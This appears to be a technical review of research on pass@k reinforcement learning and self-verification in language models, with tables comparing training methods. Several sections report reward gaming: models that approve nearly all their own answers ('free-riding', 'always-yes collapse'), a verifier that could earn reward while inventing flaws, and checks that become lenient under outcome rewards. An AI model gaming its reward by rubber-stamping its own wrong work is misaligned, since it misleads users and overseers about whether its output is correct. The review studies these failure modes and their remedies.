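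Pass@k training with separate groups raised pass@k to 24.7% but slightly lowered pass@1, to 12.7%. With random groups, pass@1 was 16.8% and pass@k was 26.7%. With the closed formula, pass@1 rose to 47.7% and pass@k to 65.0%. All three versions optimize the same objective, so much of the benefit depended on estimating it with little noise.

Two measurements suggest that the model kept exploring under pass@k training. The first is entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next words. On logic puzzles, entropy fell to a low level during ordinary training, but under pass@k training it stayed higher and began to rise after about 200 steps. The second is the share of distinct answers among wrong attempts at the mazes. It stayed flat during ordinary training and grew under pass@k training, so the model learned to vary its answers when it was likely to be wrong.

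Variety among wrong answers is useful when a verifier will test them all, but it doesn't help a user who sees only one answer.

Chen and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations for the gains. Pass@k training gives some wrong attempts credit when another attempt in their group succeeds, so they tried ordinary training with 10%, 30% or 50% of the wrong attempts' scores flipped to correct. This lowered accuracy, and larger shares lowered it more. They also tried rewarding entropy directly. The strongest setting made training collapse, and the weaker ones did not match pass@k training.

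The table below gives pass@1 and then pass@k for five models. The last column gives the results after Chen and colleagues followed pass@k training with a stage of ordinary training. Enigmata is a collection of 36 kinds of logic puzzle whose answers a program can check.

| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary training | Pass@k training | Pass@k, then ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Enigmata | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
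| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Enigmata | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, problems with images | 62.9 / 76.4 | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 | 64.4 / 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, competition mathematics | 24.6 / 54.9 | 28.8 / 57.6 | 29.0 / 60.9 | 31.4 / 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, competition mathematics | 1.0 / 9.3 | 2.0 / 12.5 | 3.0 / 17.0 | 3.3 / 13.3 |

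Chen and colleagues conclude that pass@k training does not harm pass@1. That is roughly right for these models. Compared with ordinary training, two of them lost 0.7 points, which may be noise, and the others gained between 0.2 and 5 points.

The final stage of ordinary training raised pass@1 in all five cases. Much of the small Qwen model's gain, the largest of the five, came from cryptographic puzzles, where its accuracy rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. The larger Qwen model reached 95.8% on those puzzles with ordinary training alone, so pass@k training seems to have helped the small model get past a point where it was stuck and the larger one was not. Some of the improvement could come from longer training, though in the maze experiments pass@1 had already stopped rising under ordinary training.

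In both mathematics rows, the last stage, ordinary training, raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k, as the model lost some diversity and became more reliable on each attempt. Early pass@k training therefore need not leave the finished model less reliable, because a developer can use it to find solutions and then return to rewarding each attempt separately.

Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that ordinary training puts too much weight on easy tasks. With 32 attempts per task, its total training signal is strongest on tasks the model solves half the time, while that of pass@8 training is strongest on tasks it solves 25% of the time. When they removed the training signal from easy tasks, ordinary training improved for longer but still levelled off. Shifting the emphasis even further towards hard tasks raised pass@k quickly at first but slowed the growth of pass@1.

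The best results in these experiments came from mixing the ordinary and pass@k advantages. One mixture relied mainly on the ordinary advantage for tasks where most attempts failed and mainly on the pass@k advantage where most succeeded, and it beat pure pass@k training on both measures. Even this mixture gives little weight to the few remaining failures on tasks the model usually solves, though a careful final check might catch them.

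### Studies that find a cost

*Pass@K Policy Optimization*, by Christian Walder and Deep Karkhanis of Google DeepMind, reports a clear trade-off in programming. They trained two models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and tested them on HumanEval, the 164 problems first used for Codex. Each model made 16 attempts per problem in training, and the objective was pass@1, pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

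| Training objective | Gemma 2 9B: pass@1 | Gemma 2 9B: pass@16 | Llama 3.1 8B: pass@1 | Llama 3.1 8B: pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37.7 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 72.8 |
| Pass@2 | 36.8 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 75.9 |
| Pass@4 | 36.5 | 69.5 | 64.3 | 77.8 |
| Pass@8 | 35.8 | 71.9 | 63.6 | 79.3 |

Single-attempt accuracy fell with each increase in k, and most of Llama's loss occurred by k = 2. The standard errors are below one point, so Llama's total loss of 3.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, pass@8 training lowered pass@1 by 1.6 points for Gemma and 2.5 for Llama, but raised pass@16 by 5.8 points for Gemma and about five for Llama.

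The same method had the opposite effect on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. Ordinary training stalled there, with pass@1 at 2.0% for Gemma and 3.3% for Llama. Pass@8 training raised these to 26.7% and 29.7%. Its search for varied attempts produced many more successes to learn from. During training, Gemma solved 84% of the tasks at least once, compared with 12% under ordinary training.

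Walder and Karkhanis also tried lowering k partway through training, using k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 after that. The final model had a higher pass@k than an ordinarily trained one at every k above 1, and its pass@1 was no lower. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that ending with ordinary training helps.

A third group compared several of these methods directly. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proposed an objective that lies between the average score and the best score. For a score r, it is

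(1/β) × log(average of e^(βr))

When β is close to zero, this is the average score, as in ordinary training, and as β grows, it approaches the best score. Unlike the pass@k formula, it always provides a training signal while some attempts are still wrong. With five correct attempts out of eight and β = 2, a correct attempt has an advantage of +0.24 and a wrong one has −0.40, whereas pass@4 training gives both an advantage of zero.

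The comparison included the methods of Chen and colleagues and of Walder and Karkhanis, and a third by Sadegh Mahdavi and colleagues that reweights the pass@k gradient. The models were the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. The table gives pass@1 followed by pass@32, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems. DeepMath and DAPO are the training sets.

| Method | 1.5B, DeepMath | 7B, DeepMath | 7B, DAPO |
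|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.4 / 37.5 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 24.5 / 40.0 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | 16.7 / 36.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 20.4 / 42.3 | 26.2 / 51.0 | 22.9 / 44.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | 20.9 / 41.2 | 26.3 / 49.8 | 24.4 / 45.8 |
| Risk-sensitive training | 21.3 / 42.0 | 28.6 / 48.3 | 26.4 / 44.5 |

The methods of Chen and Mahdavi match or exceed risk-sensitive training on pass@32 in most of these tests, but have a lower pass@1 in all of them. Their pass@1 is only slightly lower than with ordinary training, by at most 0.5 points for Chen's method and 1.6 for Mahdavi's. The method of Walder and Karkhanis lowers pass@1 much more and does not improve pass@32.

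Jiang and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's lack of negative advantages. The version they tested never penalizes a wrong attempt, and they report that the model's entropy collapsed quickly. Walder and Karkhanis instead found that larger values of k led to higher entropy. The two teams used different models and training software, so the collapse may come from how the method interacts with a particular setup. The results show that methods called "pass@k training" can behave very differently.

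Jiang and colleagues also compared results on individual problems, sampling 1,024 attempts at each from the 7B model. For 8% of problems, the model never succeeded after ordinary training but sometimes did after risk-sensitive training, while the reverse was true for 3%. Risk-sensitive training also moved 3% of problems from always solved to mostly solved, and 1% the other way. Overall, the model solved more of the hard problems but occasionally failed on easy ones. Best-of-n with a good verifier would hide those failures, and a self-check could have caught them, but a user with one attempt would see them.

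### Prompt interference

Barakat and colleagues explain how pass@k training can lower pass@1 even though raising one raises the other on any single prompt. The model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that improves its answer to one prompt can worsen its answer to another. Two prompts interfere negatively when the updates that help them point in partly opposite directions.

A prompt's agreement score is the inner product of its pass@1 gradient with the average pass@1 gradient over all prompts. Learning a prompt with a positive score also tends to raise average pass@1, while learning one with a negative score tends to lower it. The average score cannot be negative, because it equals the squared length of the average gradient. Ordinary training, which weights all prompts equally, therefore improves average pass@1 if the steps are small enough.

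Pass@k training gives hard prompts more weight, through the factor k(1 − p)^(k−1), so its effect on average pass@1 depends on

average over prompts of k(1 − p)^(k−1) × agreement score

If the hard prompts have negative scores, this weighted average can be negative even when the plain average is positive. A small pass@k update then lowers pass@1.

In a toy example, two prompts look almost identical to the model but need opposite answers. The model solves the easy one 86% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. Pass@10 training gives the hard prompt a weight of 3.88 and the easy one a weight of about 0.0000002, so the update moves the model almost entirely towards the hard prompt's answer. After one large step, average pass@10 rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while average pass@1 fell from 0.48 to 0.46.

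A larger k makes the weighting more extreme. Barakat and colleagues prove that if the interfering prompts are all harder than the rest, the two objectives conflict once k passes some threshold. If no prompts interfere negatively, the objectives never conflict.

To see whether real models behave this way, Barakat and colleagues measured agreement scores on MATH problems. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they kept 86 hard problems and 464 easy ones. The plain average of the scores was positive, but the pass@k weights made it negative. In a second model, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones. These tests show that a conflict can happen, but they don't measure how often, because leaving out the problems of medium difficulty made a conflict easier to find.

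They also found negative interference between programming problems, in 5.6% of pairs for one model and 23.3% for another. However, most of the strongest cases they list are pairs of problems the model already solves nearly every time. Pass@k training gives such problems almost no weight, so interference between them would not produce this conflict.

The most direct evidence comes from Barakat and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 in five independent runs. Each run used 2,000 problems and lasted 500 steps, and the model was tested on 500 other problems. The last column shows the cosine of the angle between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is negative when the two conflict.

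| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% margin of about half a point. The gradients began to conflict early and remained in conflict while pass@1 declined, as the theory predicts. But these changes are measured against the model before training. No parallel runs used ordinary training on the same problems, so part of the fall in pass@1 could come from something else in the training, such as the choice of problems. The experiment also covers only one small model, one benchmark and one value of k.

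Whether this trade helps a user depends on the verifier. The trained model delivers more correct answers than the original only if a selector recovers more than about 59% of the gap between pass@1 and pass@8, where 0% means choosing at random and 100% means choosing perfectly. The same calculation for Walder and Karkhanis's programming results, with 16 attempts, gives thresholds of 37% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. With no selector, all three trained models do worse than the originals. The selector that Sunkaraneni and colleagues built for software bugs recovered 78% of its gap, which would be enough in all three cases if it worked as well on these tasks.

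### Why the results differ

The results differ largely because ordinary training worked much better in some experiments than in others. In the mazes, on ARC-AGI-1 and on Enigmata with the small Qwen model, ordinary training left pass@1 below 15%, and pass@k training raised it by 5 to 34 points. In the programming and MATH experiments, where ordinary training worked much better, pass@k training lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 points. A model that almost always fails has little accuracy to lose and can gain a lot from finding its first successes, whereas the model in the five-run experiment began at 70%.

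This pattern comes from a few experiments with different methods, and it has exceptions. Chen and colleagues tested their small Qwen model on KORBench, a reasoning benchmark outside its training tasks. The model's pass@1 was 37.7% after ordinary training and 47.7% after pass@k training.

The effect of k's size varies between studies. Llama's pass@1 in programming fell steadily as k rose from 1 to 8. In the mazes, Chen and colleagues reached high training scores with k at 4, 8 and 16. Larger values slowed learning, but a higher learning rate made up for it.

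The methods also treat easy prompts differently. Under the plain pass@8 gradient, a prompt with a 10% success rate has about 2,200 times the weight of one with a 70% success rate. Chen and colleagues divide by the spread of group scores, which is very small for easy prompts because nearly every group succeeds. With many attempts, this cuts the ratio to about 36. Easy prompts therefore keep more influence, which should reduce the conflict that Barakat and colleagues describe, although neither team tested this.

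Even without a pass@k objective, training can raise pass@k in one model and lower it in another. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary training to two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, using the same 3,000 problems. Averaged over five competition benchmarks, pass@128 fell from 40.0% to 36.7% in the 1.5B model and rose from 34.7% to 48.0% in the 7B model. They suggest that the smaller model starts with its probability concentrated on fewer answers, and that training concentrates it further. The five-run experiment also used a 1.5B model, so its result may not hold for larger ones.

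### Accuracy and checking

Chen, Walder, Jiang, Barakat and their co-authors measured how often attempts were correct and, in several cases, how varied they were. They did not count how often a model checked an attempt, or how often its checks were right. Neither can be worked out from pass@1, which combines first drafts with later repairs.

Consider a model whose first drafts are right 60% of the time and whose checks repair a quarter of the failures. Its pass@1 is 70%. A fall to about 68%, similar to the one in the five-run experiment, could have any of these causes:

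| | First drafts correct | Failures repaired | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 25% | 70% |
| Worse drafts, same checking | 57% | 25% | 68% |
| Same drafts, worse checking | 60% | 19% | 68% |
| Much worse drafts, better checking | 50% | 35% | 68% |

Prompt interference alone could produce the results in the second row, since it can damage a model's knowledge of how to solve a problem without affecting its habit of checking. The cause of the gains is also uncertain. The small Qwen model's success in mazes may come from better route-finding, more careful checking of each path, or both.

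Measures of entropy and variety also can't establish whether a model checks its own answers. A model can propose eight different routes through a maze whether it checks all of them or none. Pass@1 depends on both the accuracy of the model's first complete answer and any corrections it makes before finishing. To measure these separately before and after pass@k training, researchers could grade the first complete answer as well as the final one, as Luo and colleagues did for command-line agents.

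### Attempts and interaction rounds

An agent that uses tools needs a round of interaction for each search or test, so with too few rounds it cannot check anything. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use at most T rounds.

Zhai and colleagues built an agent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that answered questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two rounds of searching, such as finding the director of a film and then that person's nationality. Extra attempts cannot replace the second round, because the agent does not know what to search for until the first search returns. They trained one copy of the model with an ordinary outcome reward on 200 questions and another to imitate expert searches on the same questions. They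 did not use pass@k training. They then sampled 64 attempts at each test question for each limit on the number of search rounds.

On 100 two-step questions with up to five rounds, the agent trained by reinforcement learning had a pass@1 of 33.5%, slightly below the untrained model's 36.3%. The two were about equal at four attempts. At 64 attempts, the trained agent had solved 81 questions and the untrained model 77. Lower pass@1 and higher pass@k can therefore also follow training with an ordinary outcome reward, so the combination does not by itself show that an agent was trained on pass@k.

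Zhai and colleagues conclude that training enlarged the set of questions the agent can solve at all, but the evidence is weak. The trained agent solved five questions that the untrained agent did not, and failed one that the untrained agent solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur more than a fifth of the time. An agent with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt would fail all 64 attempts about half the time, so 64 failures do not show that the agent cannot solve it.

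The difference in diversity is much larger. Over 64 attempts at a two-step question, the untrained agent produced an average of 40.1 different sequences of searches. The agent trained by reinforcement learning on an outcome reward produced 45.5, and the imitating agent, which was trained to copy expert searches, produced only 14.7. The imitating agent also solved fewer of these questions than the untrained agent (73 compared with 77).

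The results on rounds are the most relevant to checking. Performance levelled off at two rounds, the minimum that a two-step question requires, for both the untrained agent and the one trained by reinforcement learning. Allowing a third search, which the agents could have used to confirm the answer, added less than two percentage points. However, Zhai and colleagues measured this plateau at 64 attempts, where a self-check has little room to improve the result.

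Zhai and colleagues also examined what had changed within the successful attempts. The trained agent's reasoning was less probable under the untrained model than its search queries were, which suggests that training changed how the agent used the retrieved text more than what it searched for. That reasoning could include checks of the answer against the sources, but they did not separate checking from the rest.

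## Training experiments: self-checking under outcome rewards and under direct rewards

Several teams have measured how models trained with ordinary outcome rewards check their work, and others have rewarded the checking itself. None of them used pass@k training, but their results show when a reward strengthens or weakens self-checking.

### Checks and retries in small transformers

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, trained tiny language models, with 1, 4 or 16 million parameters, to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. (This is not the Yu who derived the gradient of pass@k.) Each multiplication step adds one partial product to a running total, and each Sudoku step fills in some blank cells. After each step, the model labels the step right or wrong. If it chooses "wrong", it discards the step and tries again from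 the same point.

A program can determine whether each step was correct, so the team could measure both false positives (wrong steps the model accepts) and false negatives (correct steps it rejects).

Their theorem concerns a simplified version of this process, with unlimited retries. Checking improves the final accuracy exactly when the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate add up to less than 1. To see why, let m be the chance that a proposed step is correct, a the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. The model accepts a correct step with probability m(1 − b) and a wrong one with probability (1 − m)a. It keeps proposing steps until it accepts one, so the accepted step is correct with probability

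m(1 − b) / (m(1 − b) + (1 − m)a)

This is greater than m whenever a + b is less than 1. A check that approves steps at random has error rates that add up to 1 and makes no difference, so any check better than chance helps.

Suppose 80% of proposed steps are correct and a problem takes five steps. Without checks, the model solves it 33% of the time. A poor check, which accepts 60% of wrong steps and rejects 30% of correct ones, raises this to 38%. A better check, which accepts 30% of wrong steps and rejects 10% of correct ones, raises it to 67%.

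Real models can retry only a limited number of times, and each false negative uses up a retry. The average number of proposals per accepted step is 1/(m(1 − b) + (1 − m)a), which is about 1.5 for the poor check and 1.3 for the better one. A check that approves everything needs only one proposal per step, so a more lenient check uses less compute.

The checks also helped more when errors were easier to spot. On hard Sudoku puzzles, where a wrong entry eventually breaks a rule, one 4-million-parameter model solved 5.2% without acting on its checks, 16.9% with retries, and 45.7% when it could also return to earlier steps. Returning to earlier steps did not help with multiplication, where a wrong running total looks no different from a correct one.

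### What outcome rewards did to the checks

Yu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with a 0/1 outcome reward. The table shows the results for a 4-million-parameter model on hard multiplication problems.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed steps that are correct | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| Wrong steps accepted (false positives) | 2.4% | 55.5% |
| Correct steps rejected (false negatives) | 23.6% | 1.8% |
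| Accuracy without acting on checks | 56.9% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy with checks and retries | 62.2% | 77.0% |

After training, the model was much more accurate, but its check missed more than half of the wrong steps, up from about one in 40. The check's two error rates still added up to less than 1, so checking still helped, but it added 3.4 points instead of 5.3.

Accepted steps also became less likely to be correct, even though the model was proposing better steps. Based on the rates in the table, about 99% of accepted steps were correct before training and 94% after it.

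In 25 of Yu and colleagues' comparisons, the false-negative rate fell by more than five points, and in 20 of those the false-positive rate rose. They explain that false negatives are harmful when the number of steps is limited, so reducing them raises the reward quickly. A model can reduce them by making the label "right" slightly more probable for every step, which is easier to learn than telling right steps from wrong ones.

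Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, rewarded a coding agent only when its fix passed the task's tests. This agent also ran fewer tests of its own later in training, although it had a testing tool and received reminders to use it. The decline alone does not show that the outcome reward caused it. The team then changed the agent's tools so that preparing a fix automatically ran related tests. Together with other changes to the tools, this raised accuracy by 2.0 to 4.6 points on three benchmarks, so the agent had probably been skipping tests that would have helped.

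### Exploration and optional checks

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues let the models skip their checks and trained them with reinforcement learning. The 4-million-parameter model learned to check often, especially on harder multiplication problems, when the sampling temperature during training was 1.25, but its checks remained rare at a temperature of 1. The smallest model rarely found correct solutions to hard problems, and it did not learn to check much even at the higher temperature.

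Rejecting a wrong step helps only if the model proposes a different step next. A model that varies its proposals may find a correct step on the second or third try. Checking also makes varied proposals less risky, because the model can discard bad ones before they affect the answer.

This might favour pass@k training, which kept entropy higher than ordinary training did on logic puzzles. A check that chooses among approaches is more useful when the model has several available. But Yu and colleagues increased variety through the temperature and still rewarded each attempt separately. Pass@k training also reduces how much each correct attempt adds to the reward, so it could increase or decrease checking overall.

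Training can also lead a model to stop checking its steps if the checks produce too many false negatives. Yu and colleagues replaced the model's own labels with correct ones, then added errors at chosen rates. With the false-positive rate fixed at 10%, the model learned to check 59.8% of its steps when the false-negative rate was also 10%, but stopped checking altogether when it was 40%.

By the theorem, both checks would improve accuracy if retries were unlimited, since their error rates add up to 0.2 and 0.5. But if 70% of proposals are correct, the first check needs about 1.5 proposals per accepted step and the second needs 2.2. Training can therefore eliminate a check that carries useful information because it uses too many proposals.

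Yu and colleagues trained 78 models but did not repeat the runs to measure random variation. Their models can also do only multiplication or Sudoku, so the experiments are better evidence of how checks can change in training than of how often this happens in large models.

### Judging answers and judging reasoning

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) measured self-checks in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers first trained the model on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to train separate copies, each in a different domain. Each copy judged its own attempts twice, once from the final answer alone and once from the full reasoning. For each domain, the table compares scores (in percent) before reinforcement learning with those of the copy trained in that domain.

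| Domain and benchmark | Accuracy | Judging final answers | Judging full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 56.0 → 77.7 | 72.9 → 81.2 | 91.8 → 93.8 |
| Coding, LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 → 65.0 | 84.4 → 87.5 | 95.7 → 94.2 |
| Science, GPQA-Diamond | 42.7 → 53.8 | 48.3 → 59.1 | 73.4 → 78.5 |
| Instruction following, IFEval | 79.5 → 90.9 | 81.6 → 87.4 | 72.3 → 61.6 |

Judging final answers improved in all four domains. Judging full reasoning improved in mathematics and science, slipped slightly in coding and fell by 10.7 points in instruction following. The paper explains the last result by noting that the reasoning often states a correct plan, such as writing exactly three bullet points, so a model that reads the plan may approve the response without noticing that the output does not follow it.

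The improvement in judging final answers is smaller than it looks. If the score is the share of correct verdicts, a model that approves all its own answers gets a score equal to its accuracy. In mathematics, that baseline rose from 56.0% to 77.7%, and the model's lead over it shrank from 16.9 points to 3.5. In instruction following, the trained model scored 87.4%, below the 90.9% it would have scored by approving everything. The lead also shrank in coding and science. This is partly because a more accurate model has fewer errors to find, but the scores do not show that training made the model better at finding them.

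Across the nine models in the study, accuracy had a correlation of +0.63 with scores for judging final answers and −0.53 with scores for judging full reasoning. The negative correlation weakens to about −0.35 without one model, which was trained on all the domains at once. That model's accuracy was among the highest, but its average score for judging reasoning fell from 83.3% before reinforcement learning to 58.1% after it.

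The copy trained to use tools over several rounds was the best judge of reasoning, with an average of 91.1%. The researchers suggest that tool use teaches a model to monitor its progress because it has to respond to the result of each action. If so, an outcome reward can strengthen checking when the task returns evidence along the way. However, a result from a single model is weak support for this explanation.

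### Rewarding a correct verdict

Under an outcome reward, a model gains nothing by recognising an error it cannot fix. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) rewards this recognition directly. The model writes an answer and then a verdict on it in the same response. A correct answer earns 1 if the verdict is also correct and 0.5 if the verdict is wrong. A wrong answer earns 0.25 if the model judges it wrong, and 0 otherwise.

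They compared this with an ordinary outcome reward on three sizes of Qwen2.5. The figures are percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Outcome reward: accuracy | Outcome reward: correct verdicts | Rewarded verdicts: accuracy | Rewarded verdicts: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0 | 26.8 | 26.6 | 79.8 |
| 3B | 32.5 | 35.8 | 33.9 | 77.0 |
| 7B | 41.7 | 46.6 | 44.1 | 73.7 |

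With an outcome reward alone, the share of correct self-checking verdicts was only three to five percentage points above the share of correct answers, about what a model would score by approving nearly everything. Rewarding the verdicts directly made them much more accurate and also slightly raised answer accuracy.

However, much of the change could come from learning that most answers to hard problems are wrong. Always giving the more common verdict on each benchmark would average 76.1%, 73.1% and 68.1% for the three sizes, so the trained models did only four to six points better. They did best on MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training problems. The smallest model's verdicts on it were correct 81.0% of the time, while approving every answer would have scored 56.8%.

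Pan and colleagues also report that early in training, the models approved almost all their own answers. As the answers improved, these automatic approvals earned more reward, which the team calls free-riding. The models began to identify their errors only when accuracy was rising more slowly and approval alone brought no further gains.

The reward scale favours approval. If an answer has a chance q of being correct, approving it earns q on average and rejecting it earns 0.25 + 0.25q. Approval earns more whenever q is above one third, so to maximise its reward the model should approve some answers that are probably wrong.

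### Proofs and self-assessment in DeepSeekMath-V2

Mathematical proofs are harder to check because they usually have no answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a separate verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. This verifier could get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it made up the flaws it reported. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed, and added its assessment to the verifier's reward.

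The team then used the verifier's scores to train a model, the prover, to write proofs. The prover could use the verifier's criticism to improve a proof. But when the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

Shao and colleagues responded by making self-assessment part of the reward:

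reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The verifier assigns the proof score. The self-assessment score is the product of two ratings, one for how close the prover's own score is to the verifier's and one for how well the prover's analysis supports its own score. A response in the wrong format gets no reward.

A worthless proof presented as perfect therefore earns 0, while the same proof with an accurate account of its flaws earns 0.24. A perfect proof correctly recognised as perfect earns 1. The prover thus earns more by admitting an error than by hiding it, and most by repairing it. If the prover thinks a proof is either perfect or worthless, claiming that it is perfect gives the higher expected reward only when the probability that it is perfect is above 50%. Under Pan and colleagues' scale, the threshold is one third.

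After this training, the prover could revise its own proofs until it gave itself full marks. The average quality of its proofs rose substantially as Shao and colleagues allowed more revisions, up to eight versions. The proofs it chose as the best of 32, using its own scores, were also much better than average. But DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, so these tests would not reveal a mistake that the verifier and the prover both tend to miss.

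In a larger search on competition problems, the model kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised them for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results, and the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs, so a user would have had some warning. These results do not separate the effects of the self-assessment reward, the rest of the training and the large amount of compute.

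A reward that scores the reasoning can also encourage checks. *PAPO* (2026) compared a model trained this way with one trained on outcomes alone, using olympiad problems that both had solved. The first model explicitly checked its work in 47.7% of its responses, and the second in 22.7%. In one example, both found that x = 9 solves an equation, but only the first substituted 9 back into it. Responses with checks earned higher scores for reasoning, so the training partly rewarded visible checking. Because the comparison covers only correct answers, it doesn't measure how many errors the checks caught.

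### Training only on verification

Training a model to check answers might help it solve problems, even if training it to solve problems does little for its checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics with three sizes of Qwen2.5. (This Chen team is separate from those behind Codex and pass@k training.) One copy of each model received a reward for correct answers. The other judged its own answers and received a reward only when its judgments were correct. Each training batch contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so the second copy could not earn a high reward by approving everything.

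The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks and average response length in tokens, the units of text that the model writes.

| Model size | Trained to solve: accuracy | Trained to verify: accuracy | Trained to solve: tokens | Trained to verify: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

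Training on verification alone roughly matched training on answers, and in the largest model it did so with about a quarter of the tokens. Another test suggests that the model's checks were more effective, although the shorter responses could mean that it checked less. The researchers inserted mistakes into partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems and asked each model to continue. The model trained on verification recovered much more often than the model trained on answers, which did only slightly better than the original.

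The models also judged solutions written by a DeepSeek model, and solving more problems did not reliably make them better at this. Training on answers changed the share of correct verdicts by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points for the three sizes, from smallest to largest. Training on verification raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points.

The claim that verification training is as good as answer training depends on how much answer training achieved, which may not be much on some benchmarks. Pan and colleagues list the original 7B model at 73.8% on MATH500, whereas the model scored 70.9% after answer training in this study. But on the AMC 2023 competition, the original model scored 50.6% and the answer-trained model scored 65.3%. The two evaluations used different settings, so these comparisons are only a reason to be cautious about the claim.

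The small-transformer experiments support the idea that learning to check can improve first drafts. When Yu and colleagues added examples of right and wrong steps to the training of their smallest model, its accuracy on hard multiplication rose from 2.0% to 52.7%, even when it did not act on its checks. The largest model did not improve. Yu and colleagues suggest that labelling steps forces a small model to represent the problem better and so helps it choose the next step.

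In the study by Chen, Wang and colleagues, combining both kinds of training produced the best average accuracy at two of the three model sizes. Alternating between training on answers and training on verdicts raised the 7B model's accuracy to 40.3%, compared with 37.2% when every update mixed both rewards. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own attempts. They used pairs because models that score their attempts one at a time often overrate plausible but wrong ones. The model's single-attempt accuracy was up to 8.7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

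### When a model grades itself

In all these experiments, an answer key or some other outside standard determined which verdicts earned a reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) examined training without one. Its tasks were requests with several requirements, such as writing three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". The model being trained judged which requirements its own response met, and the reward was the share it judged as met.

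After 400 training steps, the model's score on IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check requirements of this kind, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. The researchers call this failure "always-yes collapse" because the model ends up approving almost everything.

The same parameters write the responses and judge them, so training can raise the reward by changing either the writing or the judging. If the responses meet 60% of their requirements and the judge is accurate, the average reward is 0.6. The model could raise it to 1 by learning to meet every requirement or by learning to answer "yes" every time. Both earn the same reward, and the second is much easier to learn.

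The model is also likely to overrate the kinds of responses it tends to write, since the same misunderstanding can affect both a response and the model's grading of it. Once it approves everything, all its attempts get the same score, so the scores can't be used to tell which were better.

Dash and colleagues also trained the writer with the original model as a fixed judge. The writer scored 73.8% after 200 steps, so it neither improved nor collapsed. A weak judge was therefore not enough to cause the failure, which seems to come from letting the judge change along with the writer.

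Their remedy is to keep training the model on examples with known verdicts, which anchor its judgement of what meets a requirement. They also train it on its own recent responses, using only verdicts on which repeated votes mostly agree. They base each response's reward on several votes instead of one, and penalise "yes" votes on requirements when the response has failed overall.

After 100 steps with all these measures and eight votes per requirement, the model scored 77.0%, about three points above where it started. An overly strong penalty made it too reluctant to approve good responses. Training with separate, larger judges raised the score to 82.4% and 84.0% after 200 steps, and to 84.2% and 85.0% after 500. The measures prevented collapse, at least over this short run, but did not make self-grading a good substitute for a strong outside verifier.

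The lenient checks in the small transformers were a milder problem than always-yes collapse, where the approval itself produces the reward. Approving a wrong step saved compute, but a wrong final answer still received no reward.

Pass@k training could make such leniency more damaging. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 20% of wrong attempts. In a group of eight wrong attempts, it would approve at least one 83% of the time, and the whole group would count as a success. Under ordinary training, only the wrongly approved attempts would receive the reward.

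### The missing comparison

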